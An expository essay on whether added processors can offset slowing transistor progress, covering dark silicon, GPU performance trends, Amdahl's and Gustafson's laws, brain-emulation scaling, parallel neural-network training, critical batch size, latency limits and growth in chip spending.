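Later, the number of switchings per unit of energy only doubled with each generation, instead of rising 2.8-fold. Since the number of transistors also doubled, the clock frequency had to stay the same to keep power constant. Using the extra transistors to build one larger core would have made it only 1.4 times as fast, whereas using them to add a second core doubled the peak amount of work.

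In the interview Muehlhauser (2013), *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*, Esmaeilzadeh dates the change of strategy to 2004, when Intel cancelled a planned single-core design. He recalls that people generally expected the number of cores to keep growing for a long time, and that many thought chips would eventually have thousands.

That expectation depended on energy efficiency. At constant power, a chip's switchings per second can grow only as fast as its switchings per unit of energy. When the number of transistors doubles from one generation to the next, they can all run at the old frequency if efficiency also doubles. If the voltage stays fixed and efficiency improves only 1.4-fold, about 70% of them can run at that frequency.

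### The dark silicon objection

Dark silicon is the part of a chip that has to stay switched off at all times because the chip can't use enough power to run everything. Esmaeilzadeh and his colleagues argued in 2011 that it would soon end the benefits of adding cores. They combined three models:

1. A model of transistors projected area, speed and power over five process generations, from 45 to 8 nanometres. One version used the targets in the industry's ITRS roadmap, and another used more conservative projections by Shekhar Borkar.
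2. A model of single cores scaled the two fitted curves to each future generation.
3. A model of whole chips calculated how fast a given set of cores would run a given program, taking into account memory, caches and the share of the program that can run in parallel.

They then searched for the best possible chip for each program, adding cores to each design until the chip ran out of area or power, or until more cores stopped helping. The cores were limited to 111 square millimetres and 125 watts, the same as in a four-core Intel chip of 2008, which was also the baseline for speed. The search covered designs with a few powerful cores, like ordinary processors (CPUs), and designs with many simple ones, like graphics processors (GPUs).

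If performance had doubled with every generation, it would have risen 32-fold. The projections fell far short of that for typical programs.

| Speedup after five generations | ITRS projections | Conservative projections |
|---|---|---|
| One core of the same design | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Average program, CPU-like chip | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Average program, GPU-like chip | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Best program, CPU-like chip | 46.6 | 10.9 |
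| Upper bound for perfectly parallel work | 59 | 11.3 |

The often-quoted "24-fold gap" between the target and the ITRS projection is a difference, 32 minus 7.9. The target is about four times the projected performance. The annual growth rate depends on when the last generation arrives. In the 2011 paper, it arrives in 2024 under the ITRS projections, which makes 7.9-fold growth equivalent to 16% a year. A revised version, *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (2013), spreads the same growth over ten years, which is 23% a year.

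The choice of programs explains much of the shortfall. The study used 12 programs from PARSEC, a collection of parallel software that includes option pricing, fluid simulation and video encoding. Between 75% and 99.99% of the work in each could run in parallel. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues raised the power limit to 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs still ran no more than ten times as fast as on the baseline chip. In the 2013 version, the ideal CPU-like chip under the ITRS projections would have 442 cores, but 35 cores would already deliver 90% of its speedup. Much of the silicon in these projections would stay dark even with more power, because the programs have no use for more cores.

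The figures in the conservative column are a stronger reason to doubt that builders can simply add cores. Over five generations, 32 times as many cores fit on the chip, but each core still uses about 22% of its original power, so running them all at full speed would take seven times the available power. Within the power limit, even perfectly parallel work speeds up only 11.3-fold in ten years, a doubling every 2.9 years. If efficiency improves as slowly as Borkar projected, a chip of fixed size and power can't keep up two-year doubling.

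Esmaeilzadeh told Muehlhauser that some people in industry and academia had found the conclusions too pessimistic, but that physicists who worked on transistors had confirmed that the problem was serious. His group's preliminary measurements also suggested that the projections had been too optimistic. The model leans towards optimism in several ways, such as assuming that cores lose no time coordinating with one another.

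Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011), in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*, disputed the conclusion. Under the power equation, running all the cores at a lower voltage and frequency is at least one alternative to leaving some dark. The 2013 version doesn't recommend dark silicon either, and describes smaller chips as the more likely choice for manufacturers.

The objection is much weaker against adding chips. The study held area and power constant, as is usual in designing a processor for a desktop computer or a server. The builder of a data centre can install a second chip with its own 125 watts and cooling. This doubles the computing power, but it also doubles the silicon and the electricity use, so efficiency doesn't improve. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a prediction from a 2004 study that heat would become the main obstacle for massively parallel machines. Spreading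 the processors out makes them easier to cool, but signals then take longer to travel between them.

### What graphics processors achieved

Ray tracing, a graphics calculation that treats each ray of light separately, was an exception to the pessimistic picture even in 2011. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues applied their method to it, the best chip of the final generation had 4,864 cores and only 8% dark silicon. GPUs were designed for this kind of work. They contain thousands of simple cores, and groups of these cores carry out the same instruction on different data. Training a neural network suits GPUs equally well because it consists largely of multiplying matrices.

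In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured how fast Nvidia's data-centre GPUs improved. They collected data on 102 GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each quantity in the data.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers | 62% | 1.43 years |
| Speed with 32-bit numbers | 51% | 1.67 years |
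| Speed with 64-bit numbers | 20–40% | 2.05–3.79 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years |
| Power | 4.6% | 15 years |

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can exchange per second with its main memory, which is on separate chips. For 64-bit numbers, growth is faster for GPUs with many 64-bit units than for those with few.

The speeds are theoretical peaks. They assume that the chip runs at a clock frequency it can hold only briefly and that data always arrive when needed. The 2011 projections were for complete programs, including the parts that do not run in parallel, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, for the fastest GPU of each year, 16-bit speed per watt doubled every 1.57 years, almost twice as fast as the conservative upper bound of 2011 for perfectly parallel work at constant power.

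Nvidia exceeded the bound by using methods that the 2011 model did not include. The 2013 version recommended two of them, specialisation and approximate computing. It cited research in which chips designed for a single application were about a thousand times as efficient as general-purpose processors. Approximate computing saves energy by tolerating small errors. AI chips now use both methods, with circuits built for multiplying matrices and with numbers that have few digits. The success of GPUs therefore doesn't refute the warning that adding general-purpose cores would bring diminishing returns.

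### Where the gain came from

Del Sozzo and his colleagues name the sources of the improvement but do not say how much each contributed. A rough estimate is possible from a 2024 presentation by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which compared the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion operations per second, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion. The gain is about a thousandfold in eight years, but the P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers. The B200 figure also assumes sparsity, a method that doubles the speed by skipping zeros when at least two of every four numbers are zero.

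Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so going from 16 bits to 4 contributes a factor of four. Silicon's contribution comes from transistor counts and chip sizes. The total is the product of the factors below, so the number of doublings in each factor can be added to get the total number of doublings.

| Source | Factor, 2016–2024 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Higher transistor density | at least 4.8 | 2.3 |
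| Larger chips | at most 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Two chips in one package | 2 | 1.0 |
| More 16-bit arithmetic per transistor | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 4 | 2.0 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | about 1,050 | 10.0 |

The fourth row covers whatever the other rows don't, including specialised circuits, faster clocks and transistors that Nvidia moved from other uses. The split between density and chip size is uncertain because it assumes each half of the B200 is as large as printing equipment allows.

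Higher density, which depends on shrinking transistors, accounts for less than a quarter of the doublings, which is why AI chips could improve so quickly while transistor doubling slowed. But a forecaster who extrapolates the total needs to consider which of the sources can contribute again.

**Density** can still rise, but slowly. It doubled about every 3.5 years between these two chips, and the newest process generations offer much less.

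Making chips larger can add little more computing power, because the largest GPUs are already close to the maximum size that the printing equipment can produce. Parallel design helped manufacturers reach that size. Bostrom suggested in 1997 that they could make much bigger chips if the chips could tolerate errors, and a GPU can, because a defect in one core doesn't affect the rest. The full chip design for Nvidia's H100 generation has 18,432 ordinary 32-bit cores, but Nvidia sells it with 16,896 or 14,592 of them working, so it can still sell chips with a few defects.

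Putting several chips in one package can go further. Nvidia sold boards with two GPU chips in the early 2010s, but the link between the chips was slow. The two halves of the B200 have a custom high-bandwidth connection. Del Sozzo and colleagues list such packages among the short-term solutions that may soon bring diminishing returns. The warning is fair for a single package, which can hold only so much silicon and get rid of only so much heat. It matters less for total computing power, because a builder can put the next chip in another package. Each additional chip still needs its own silicon and power.

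Specialised circuits provide mostly a one-time gain, because chips can switch from general-purpose to specialised arithmetic only once. Nvidia introduced its matrix circuits, called Tensor Cores, in 2017. An ordinary core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, while each first-generation Tensor Core performed 64 of each by multiplying two four-by-four matrices. Later generations have made further progress by handling larger matrices.

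The trend researchers find depends on how they treat this switch. Epoch AI analysed ordinary and specialised circuits separately, over a wider range of devices, and found 16-bit speed growing by 36% a year instead of 62%, which means it doubles every 2.3 years instead of every 1.4. Del Sozzo and his colleagues prefer to combine the two kinds of circuit because they compete for the same space on a chip. Combining them better describes what buyers have obtained so far, but the slower rate may be the better guide for a forecast, since it leaves out most of the jump from one kind of circuit to the other.

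Nvidia also made space on its chips by cutting circuitry for 64-bit calculations. The 64-bit speed of its leading GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. In 2025, AMD's best GPU was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at these calculations. Most AI work doesn't need 64-bit numbers, so the cut was sensible, but Nvidia has little 64-bit circuitry left to remove.

Lowering precision can speed up chips only so far. A number stored in 4 bits can take only 16 values, and two more halvings would reduce it to a single bit. Each halving usually doubles speed, so those two would make chips at most four times as fast, and the loss of accuracy could make them useless for many purposes long before that. Converting a model to shorter numbers also takes extra computation. Del Sozzo and his colleagues consider it implausible that the number of bits will keep falling, so they reject Huang's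 thousandfold gain as a measure of the trend.

Their own figures are partly subject to the effect, because the 16-bit and 32-bit trends each include one step down in precision. The early part of the 16-bit trend uses 32-bit speeds, since Nvidia's GPUs had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016. The 32-bit trend includes a Tensor Core format that keeps fewer digits than ordinary 32-bit numbers.

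Skipping zeros can't be repeated in its present form either, and it only helps when the data have enough zeros in the right places.

The table has no row for power because power does no arithmetic itself, but lets more transistors run at once or run faster. The leading GPU was rated at 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025, and the fitted growth in power for the fastest GPUs is 8.6% a year. If speed rose in proportion to power, this growth would account for about a sixth of the doublings in 16-bit speed. Manufacturers can keep raising the power of a package as long as buyers can cool it.

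Suppose the one-time gains end and future growth comes only from higher density and more silicon. If density doubles every 3.5 years, the compensation formula shows that the total area of silicon must double every 4.7 years for computing power to keep doubling every two years. For 16-bit speed to keep doubling every 1.43 years, the area would have to double every 2.4 years, or every 1.7 years if density doubles only every ten years.

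### Memory as a reason to add chips

Arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory speed. The leading GPU of 2007 could perform about 4.5 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from its main memory. The B300 of 2025 can perform about 290, using 16-bit numbers. Unless a program performs hundreds of operations on each byte it fetches, the arithmetic circuits are idle much of the time. Memory bandwidth, which doubled every 3.4 years, then limits how much a faster chip speeds up the program.

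Sandberg and Bostrom anticipated a similar problem in 2008. In their data, the working memory that a dollar buys grew tenfold every 4.8 years, but memory access time improved tenfold only every 18.9 years. A brain emulation has to update all of its stored data continually, so they expected it might need more processors, each with its own memory, instead of a few very powerful ones.

Adding whole chips avoids part of the problem because each chip comes with its own memory and memory connection. Doubling the number of chips therefore doubles total memory bandwidth along with arithmetic capacity, whereas doubling the arithmetic circuits on one chip leaves its bandwidth unchanged. A program limited by memory bandwidth could keep doubling in speed every two years if the number of chips doubled a little more often than every five years and each chip could work mostly on data in its own memory.

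## Which computations can be divided among many processors

Additional processors are useful only if they can work at the same time. They can't always do so, because some steps of a computation have to wait for the results of earlier steps. Processors that share a task also have to exchange data, which takes time that a single processor would not need. Engineers usually estimate the effect of waiting with Amdahl's law or Gustafson's law, which seem to conflict. For a program that is 1% serial running on 1,000 processors, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 91 and Gustafson's law gives 990.

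### Amdahl's law: finishing the same task sooner

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, disputed the idea that further progress required parallel computers. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary programs did housekeeping, such as moving data into place, and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to be sequential. On a machine built for one purpose, its share might fall by half, but probably not to a third of its original size. If housekeeping still took between a seventh and a fifth of the time, the machine could become at most five to seven times as fast, however quickly it did everything else.

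The paper contains no equations, but the argument is easy to put into one. Let a program take one unit of time on one processor, and let s be the serial fraction, the share of that time that only one processor can work on. If N processors divide the rest equally, the program takes s + (1 − s)/N, and

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 1% of a computation is serial, 100 processors take 0.01 + 0.0099 of the time one processor takes, a speedup of 50. With 1,000 processors the speedup is 91, and it can never exceed 1/s, where s is the serial fraction, or 100 in this case. Parallel efficiency, the speedup divided by the number of processors, falls from 50% with 100 processors to 9% with 1,000.

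This limits how far additional processors can make up for slower ones. Suppose that doubling every three years instead of every two, for ten years, leaves each processor 3.2 times slower than it would have been. If 1% of a computation is serial, 100 of the faster processors would run it 160 times as fast as one slow processor, which no number of slow processors can match. Slow processors could still match ten of the faster ones, but it would take 41 of them instead of the 32 needed if all the work could be divided.

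Amdahl also argued against multiple processors on economic grounds, but that argument no longer holds. Data from the 1960s suggested that a computer's performance grew with the square of its cost, so doubling the hardware in a single machine should quadruple its performance. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver only 1.8 times the performance. Pollack's rule now favors adding processors, because enlarging a core brings diminishing gains in speed.

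### Gustafson's law: doing a larger task in the same time

Two decades later, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories had a machine with 1,024 processors. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 for three programs, which calculated beam stress, surface waves and unstable fluid flow. He gave their serial share as 0.4 to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of only about 110 to 200.

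Gustafson's explanation was that people with a larger machine rarely run the same problem on it. They use a finer grid or simulate more steps, and choose the size so that the program still finishes in an acceptable time. The divisible part of the work grows with the machine, while serial parts such as loading the program stay about the same. It is then more natural to hold the running time constant. Let s′ be the serial share of the time on the parallel machine. One processor would need s′ for the serial part and N times as long for the rest, so

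speedup = s′ + (1 − s′) × N

With s′ at 1% and 1,000 processors, this gives 990.

The two formulas don't contradict each other, because s and s′ are shares of different running times. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, gives an example with ten processors that spend 6 seconds on serial work and 4 seconds on parallel work. The serial share is 60% on the parallel machine. One processor would need 6 + 40 = 46 seconds, of which the serial part is only 13%. Putting 60% into Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1.6, but putting in 13% gives 4.6, the same as Gustafson's formula. In general,

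s = s′ / (s′ + (1 − s′) × N)

Shi converts the Sandia figures this way and gets serial fractions of 0.0004 to 0.0008%. With these fractions, Amdahl's formula gives the speedups that Gustafson measured. The next table compares a task of fixed size, where s is 1%, with one that grows with the machine, where s′ is 1%.

| Processors | Speedup, fixed task | Speedup, growing task | Serial fraction (s) of the growing task |
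|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 99 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 91 | 990 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 9,900 | 0.0001% |

The last column shows that Gustafson's result requires the serial fraction to fall tenfold each time the machine becomes ten times as large, which happens only if the task grows too. A researcher can therefore expect results like those in the third column when simulating a larger brain in the same three months, but not when trying to run the same simulation in a day.

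### The cost of communication

Neither formula has a term for communication, which Shi points out makes the serial fraction hard to measure. Timing a program includes communication and memory access in the serial fraction, but counting its instructions leaves them out, so a prediction based on instruction counts may never match a real run.

A rough way to include communication is to add a term that grows with the number of processors:

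time = s + (1 − s)/N + c × N

Suppose the serial fraction is 1% and each processor adds communication time equal to a millionth of the original running time. The speedup is 50 with 100 processors and 83 with 1,000, but it falls to 50 with 10,000. Beyond about 1,000 processors, adding more makes the program slower.

Whether communication grows this quickly depends on the task. In a weather simulation, a processor that handles one patch of the atmosphere mainly needs data from the neighbouring patches, however many patches there are. A brain simulation is harder to divide because many of the brain's connections are long.

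### Simulating brains in parallel

Sandberg and Bostrom considered brain models well suited to parallel computers, since neurons all act at once and mostly affect others nearby. Their best evidence was a 2006 simulation on an IBM Blue Gene computer, with 11 billion synapses and 22 million neurons, about 1/4,000 of the number in a human brain. Performance rose in proportion to the number of processors up to 4,096. At 8,192 the overhead was 23%, so doubling from 4,096 made the simulation only about 1.6 times as fast. Simulating one second of activity took 5,942 seconds.

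Another team used 4,096 processors to simulate 8 million simpler neurons, each with 6,300 synapses, at a tenth of real-time speed. They achieved this partly by reducing communication between processors. When neurons on one processor sent signals (spikes) to neurons on another, the program combined the signals into a single message.

These results supported the forecast only weakly, because a whole brain is thousands of times larger. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (*CerebroSim*, 2026) have since run a full-size model, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on 18,432 nodes of the supercomputer LineShine, each with 608 processor cores. They tested how well the simulation scaled when a model of fixed size ran on more nodes, as in Amdahl's law, and when the model grew along with the machine, as in Gustafson's.

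| Test | Nodes | Parallel efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain, fixed size | 4,608 to 18,432 | 94% |
| Half brain, fixed size | 2,304 to 9,216 | 93% |
| Half brain, fixed size | 2,304 to 18,432 | 71% |
| Model grows with the machine | 144 to 18,432 | 91% |
| Same, including start and finish | 144 to 18,432 | 77% |

A simulation of half a brain was too small to use 18,432 nodes efficiently. Doubling the nodes from 9,216 made it only 1.5 times as fast, because each node finished its calculations so quickly that it had to wait for messages. Simulating the whole brain gave each node twice as much work, which kept the nodes busy.

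This efficiency was possible partly because signals in the brain take time to travel, on average 76 time steps in this model, so the machine can send a message while it calculates the steps in between. Feng and colleagues also bundle messages that share part of their route, because the messages average 357 bytes and network links work best with several thousand. Their method made the simulation between 1.6 and 3.6 times as fast as it was with standard communication software.

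Parallel efficiency compares a machine with a smaller part of itself, so it can be high even when both are slow. The whole-brain simulation ran at 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the peak speed of the nodes it used, while LineShine reaches roughly 80% of its peak on the Linpack test. A forecaster who compares a brain estimate with a Linpack score therefore assumes that software will use the hardware far better than this simulation did. The model is also simple, with neurons that only add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. Its synapses never change, so it can't learn.

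The most important sequential limit on brain emulation is the time step. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest steps of about 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps for each second of brain activity. A message takes about one microsecond to cross one link of LineShine's network, which leaves time for nearly a hundred such trips per step at real speed, but only one at a hundred times real speed. Adding processors can therefore make an emulated brain larger or more detailed, but it can't make the brain run arbitrarily fast.

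### How developers divide the training of a neural network

Training a large neural network is a long series of nearly identical steps. In each step, the network processes a batch of examples, which for a language model are tokens (words or pieces of words). A forward pass through the network's layers produces predictions, and a backward pass calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the error. The software then updates the parameters. Each step uses the parameters from the previous step, so the steps have to run in order. Within a step, developers can divide the matrix multiplications, which make up almost all of the computation, among processors in several ways.

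In data parallelism, every group of GPUs holds a complete copy of the network.

1. The software divides the batch among the copies.
2. Each copy calculates a gradient from its own share.
3. The copies exchange their gradients and add them up.
4. Every copy makes the same update, so all of them stay identical.

Each copy of the model must receive about two numbers per parameter in every step, however many tokens it processed. Larger batches therefore reduce the amount of communication relative to calculation.

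Tensor parallelism divides each layer's parameter matrices among GPUs. Each GPU multiplies its block by the matching part of the input to produce partial sums, which the GPUs have to add together before the next layer can begin. They do this in every layer, in both the forward and the backward pass, so the links between them must be very fast. Developers have usually kept tensor parallelism within a single server of eight GPUs.

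In pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold different layers, and the data pass from one to the next as on an assembly line. If the whole batch moved through together, only one stage would be busy at a time. Developers therefore cut the batch into m microbatches that follow each other through the P stages. A stage is idle while the line fills and empties, for a share of the time equal to

(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

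With eight stages, each stage is idle 47% of the time for 8 microbatches and 10% for 64. A newer schedule fills the gaps with a part of the backward pass that no other stage is waiting for. It can eliminate the idle time with about two microbatches per stage.

Some networks also contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only one or a few of them. Developers can place the experts on different GPUs.

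Large training runs combine these methods because each becomes inefficient when scaled up alone. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate which combination needs the least network traffic for a model without experts. If the cluster becomes 16 times as large, the number of model copies and the number of pipeline stages should each double, and the number of GPUs that share a matrix should quadruple.

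Data parallelism alone would not be enough for the largest clusters. If xAI put a copy of the network on each of Colossus's 200,000 chips and divided a batch of 17 million tokens among them, each chip would get 84 tokens. To keep busy, an Nvidia H100 needs to do about 300 multiplications for each byte it fetches from memory, and with 84 tokens it would do fewer than 84. Even if the network could fit on one chip, the chip would spend more than 70% of the time waiting for data from memory.

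### The critical batch size

Larger batches would give more processors something to do, but they help only up to a point. A gradient calculated from a few examples is mostly noise. Averaging over more examples makes it more accurate, so the network can take larger steps and needs fewer of them. Once the average is accurate, further examples hardly change it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, named the turning point the critical batch size. Their model of the trade-off amounts to two equations:

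steps = minimum steps × (1 + Bcrit/B)

examples = minimum examples × (1 + B/Bcrit)

where B is the batch size and Bcrit the critical batch size.

| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| a tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| critical | 2 | 2 |
| ten times critical | 1.1 | 11 |

If each processor handles one example per step, the first equation gives a training time on B processors that follows Amdahl's law exactly, with a serial fraction of 1/(1 + Bcrit). A critical batch of a million tokens corresponds to a serial fraction of about one in a million. Because the fraction is so small, tens of thousands of processors can share the work of training a neural network.

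McCandlish and colleagues proposed estimating the critical batch size from the gradient noise scale, which compares the variation among the gradients of single examples with the size of the average gradient. Across eight tasks, the noise scale was within about a factor of ten of the largest useful batch, which ranged from tens of thousands of images for a standard recognition task to millions of game situations for a program that played Dota 2. The noise scale also rose during training, since it takes more examples to determine how to improve a network that makes few errors.

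Later researchers have measured the critical batch size directly. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and looked for the batch size at which training took 20% more steps than with perfect scaling. This critical batch size grew when they trained on more data, but hardly changed when they enlarged the models and kept the amount of data fixed. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, also found that it depends on the amount of data, not the size of the model.

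*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the fit of Zhang and colleagues in tokens:

Bcrit = 22.91 × D^0.47

where D is the number of training tokens. For 10 billion tokens, the critical batch is 1.1 million tokens. For 10 trillion, it is 29 million, although this is far beyond the range of the measurements. The number of steps is D divided by the batch size, so it grows as D^0.53. With a thousand times as much data, developers can use batches 26 times as large, but they also have to take 39 times as many steps in sequence.

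The constant in this formula is less certain than the trend. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports experiments with 10.4 billion training tokens, for which the formula gives a critical batch of 1.2 million tokens. In those experiments, batches of 2 million tokens did almost as well as batches of 256,000.

The trend may not continue. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) resumed training two OLMo language models from copies saved at various points, trying several batch sizes on each copy to find the largest that did no harm. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens for both the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models. If it stays level, the number of steps will eventually grow in proportion to the data. Merrill and colleagues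 also found that the noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, so the 2018 method is unreliable for language models, although the concept has held up.

Their measurements suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them during training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way with 43% fewer steps than the original run, and it came out slightly better.

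### Limits from data movement and latency

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use these facts to estimate the largest training run that can finish in three months. They find that H100-generation GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data in runs above about 10^28 FLOP, and that no number of GPUs can finish a run above about 10^31 FLOP in time.

The higher limit comes from latency, the minimum delay before a calculation or message is complete, however small it is. It can be derived in a few steps:

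1. Starting a matrix multiplication on a GPU and exchanging the result takes at least about 9 microseconds in total.
2. A network with 100 layers, each with two matrices, needs 200 multiplications in sequence for the forward pass and 200 for the backward pass. One training step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
3. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such steps.
4. With 4 million tokens per batch, the network can process at most 8.6 × 10^15 tokens.
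5. By a common rule, a network should have one parameter for every 20 training tokens, which gives 4.3 × 10^14 parameters.
6. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter and token, or 2 × 10^31 FLOP in total.

Training runs in 2024 were far below this limit. A typical matrix multiplication on one GPU took 1 to 10 milliseconds, so a few microseconds of delay hardly mattered.

The lower limit comes from bandwidth, both in memory and between GPUs. When GPUs share a matrix, each one does arithmetic in proportion to the area of its block but exchanges data in proportion to the block's side. Halving the side cuts the arithmetic to a quarter but the communication only to a half. Once the blocks are so small that communication takes longer than arithmetic, additional GPUs still speed up training, but each contributes less. Faster links between servers, which Nvidia already sold in 2024, would raise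 this limit to about 10^30 FLOP.

The largest training run at the time was about a hundred times below 10^28 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that training compute would grow 4.2-fold a year, which would close the gap around the start of 2028. But their estimates depend strongly on uncertain inputs, because both limits rise with the square of the batch size and of the training time, and fall with the square of the number of layers. If developers can use batches of 17 million tokens instead of 4 million, as the OLMo measurements suggest, both limits rise about 18-fold. The critical batch size is therefore the main uncertainty in how far training can be divided.

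A slowdown in transistor doubling would not necessarily bring these limits closer. The latency limit does not depend on how fast each GPU calculates. In the formula, the bandwidth limit depends on how fast data can move compared with how fast the GPU calculates. If GPUs were half as fast but had the same memory and network bandwidth, this limit would be 16 times as high. Developers would need twice as many GPUs for the same work, but each would spend less time waiting. The factor of 16 is doubtful because the formula is so sensitive to this ratio, but the formula does favour using more, slower chips.

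### Training at several sites

A developer who can't get enough chips or power in one place may want to train a network at several sites. Tensor parallelism is impractical over long distances because the GPUs would have to wait for data from a distant site hundreds of times in each step. Data parallelism needs only one exchange per step, though that exchange is large.

Suppose two sites train a network with a trillion parameters, stored as 2-byte numbers, and together sustain 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. With 17 million tokens per batch, each step takes about 2.5 seconds of calculation. Each site then has to receive 2 terabytes of gradients. A link that carries a terabit per second in each direction takes 16 seconds to transfer them, more than six times as long as the calculation. Distance matters much less than bandwidth, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about 5 milliseconds.

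Developers can install more fibre, or they can let each site take many steps alone before combining the results. With one exchange every 100 steps, the same link would add only about 6% to the training time. But the two copies of the network diverge between exchanges, so it may learn less from each token. A second site adds throughput most easily when it trains a different model or runs models that are already trained.

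### Many copies and one long chain of reasoning

Running trained models is the easiest work to divide. If a thousand people each ask a separate question, a company can answer them on a thousand groups of chips that never communicate with each other. Twice as many chips can answer twice as many questions, and neither law sets a practical limit.

One long chain of reasoning is hard to divide among many processors, because a language model normally writes one token at a time and each token depends on all the earlier ones. More chips can share the work on each token, but they can't begin the 1,000th token until the 999th exists.

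We can use the figures from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph to estimate roughly how much additional chips help. Suppose a model has a trillion one-byte parameters and uses all of them for every token. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, so one chip's bandwidth would allow a token every 0.3 seconds, and N chips would divide this time by N. The 200 multiplications in sequence add 1.8 milliseconds per token, at 9 microseconds each, and more chips can't reduce this delay.

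| Chips working on one chain | Time per token | Tokens per second | Time for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 milliseconds | 49 | 5.7 hours |
| 160 | 3.7 milliseconds | 273 | 1 hour |
| 1,600 | 2.0 milliseconds | 503 | 33 minutes |
| no limit | 1.8 milliseconds | 556 | 30 minutes |

Going from 16 chips to 1,600 makes the chain about ten times as fast. The same 1,600 chips, divided into a hundred groups of 16, could instead run a hundred chains at the original speed, for a total of 4,900 tokens per second. In practice they could run many more, because a chip can use each parameter it fetches from memory for several chains at once. Better software and faster links would reduce the delay of 9 microseconds, and some systems guess several tokens ahead and check the guesses together. These methods speed up the chain by some factor, but they don't make its speed proportional to the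 number of chips.

Many short computations run in parallel can sometimes replace a long one. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts at once give a 63% chance of at least one success. This works well when correct answers are easy to recognise, as with a computer program that has to pass a test. It doesn't help when every attempt fails at the same point, or when the solution needs a long series of steps that each build on the last.

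The third premise of the argument for parallelism therefore holds for throughput, the total work done per unit of time, but not for the speed of a single sequence of steps. This limit matters less for a transistor slowdown than Amdahl's law might suggest, because designers have used most additional transistors for circuits that work side by side since clock speeds levelled off. A longer doubling time therefore mostly reduces throughput, which buyers can make up for with more chips. A forecast that depends on a single model running faster requires shorter delays or fewer sequential steps, even if transistor density returns to its old trend.

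## Whether money and electricity allow enough processors

The last premise of the argument for parallelism is that someone will pay for the additional processors. Buyers have already done this once. In Epoch AI's sales data, a dollar spent on AI chips bought only 3% more speed in the first quarter of 2024 than a year earlier, but quarterly spending rose from $3.8 billion to $22.4 billion, so the total computing power of the chips sold grew about sixfold.

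Spending could grow this fast because it started low. It reached $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and another sixfold increase would bring it to about $360 billion a quarter. That is more than the combined amount the four technology companies that build the most data centres now invest in all their buildings and equipment.

### How growth in spending softens a slowdown

According to Epoch AI's figures for November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models (the most advanced of their time) grows fivefold a year, and the cost of training them grows 3.5-fold. The price-performance of AI chips grows 1.49-fold. The last two figures roughly reproduce the first, since

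3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2

Measured in doublings, about three quarters of the growth in training computation therefore comes from higher spending. The close match is partly luck, because the trend in training computation starts in 2020, while the one in price-performance covers only 2023 to 2025. If price-performance grew at either end of its confidence interval (36% or 66% a year), the product would be 4.8 or 5.8, still within the range of 4 to 6 that Epoch AI gives for the growth of training computation.

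If price-performance slowed to doubling every three years, or 1.26-fold growth a year, while spending kept growing 3.5-fold a year, training computation would double every 5.6 months instead of every 5.0. The slowdown would have a larger effect if spending grew more slowly, because improvements in price-performance would then account for more of the total growth.

| Yearly growth in spending | Doubling time at current chip progress | Doubling time after the slowdown | Lag after ten slow years |
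|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 5.0 months | 5.6 months | 1.0 year |
| 1.68-fold | 9.1 months | 11.1 months | 1.8 years |
| 1.2-fold | 1.2 years | 1.7 years | 2.9 years |
| none | 1.7 years | 3.0 years | 4.2 years |

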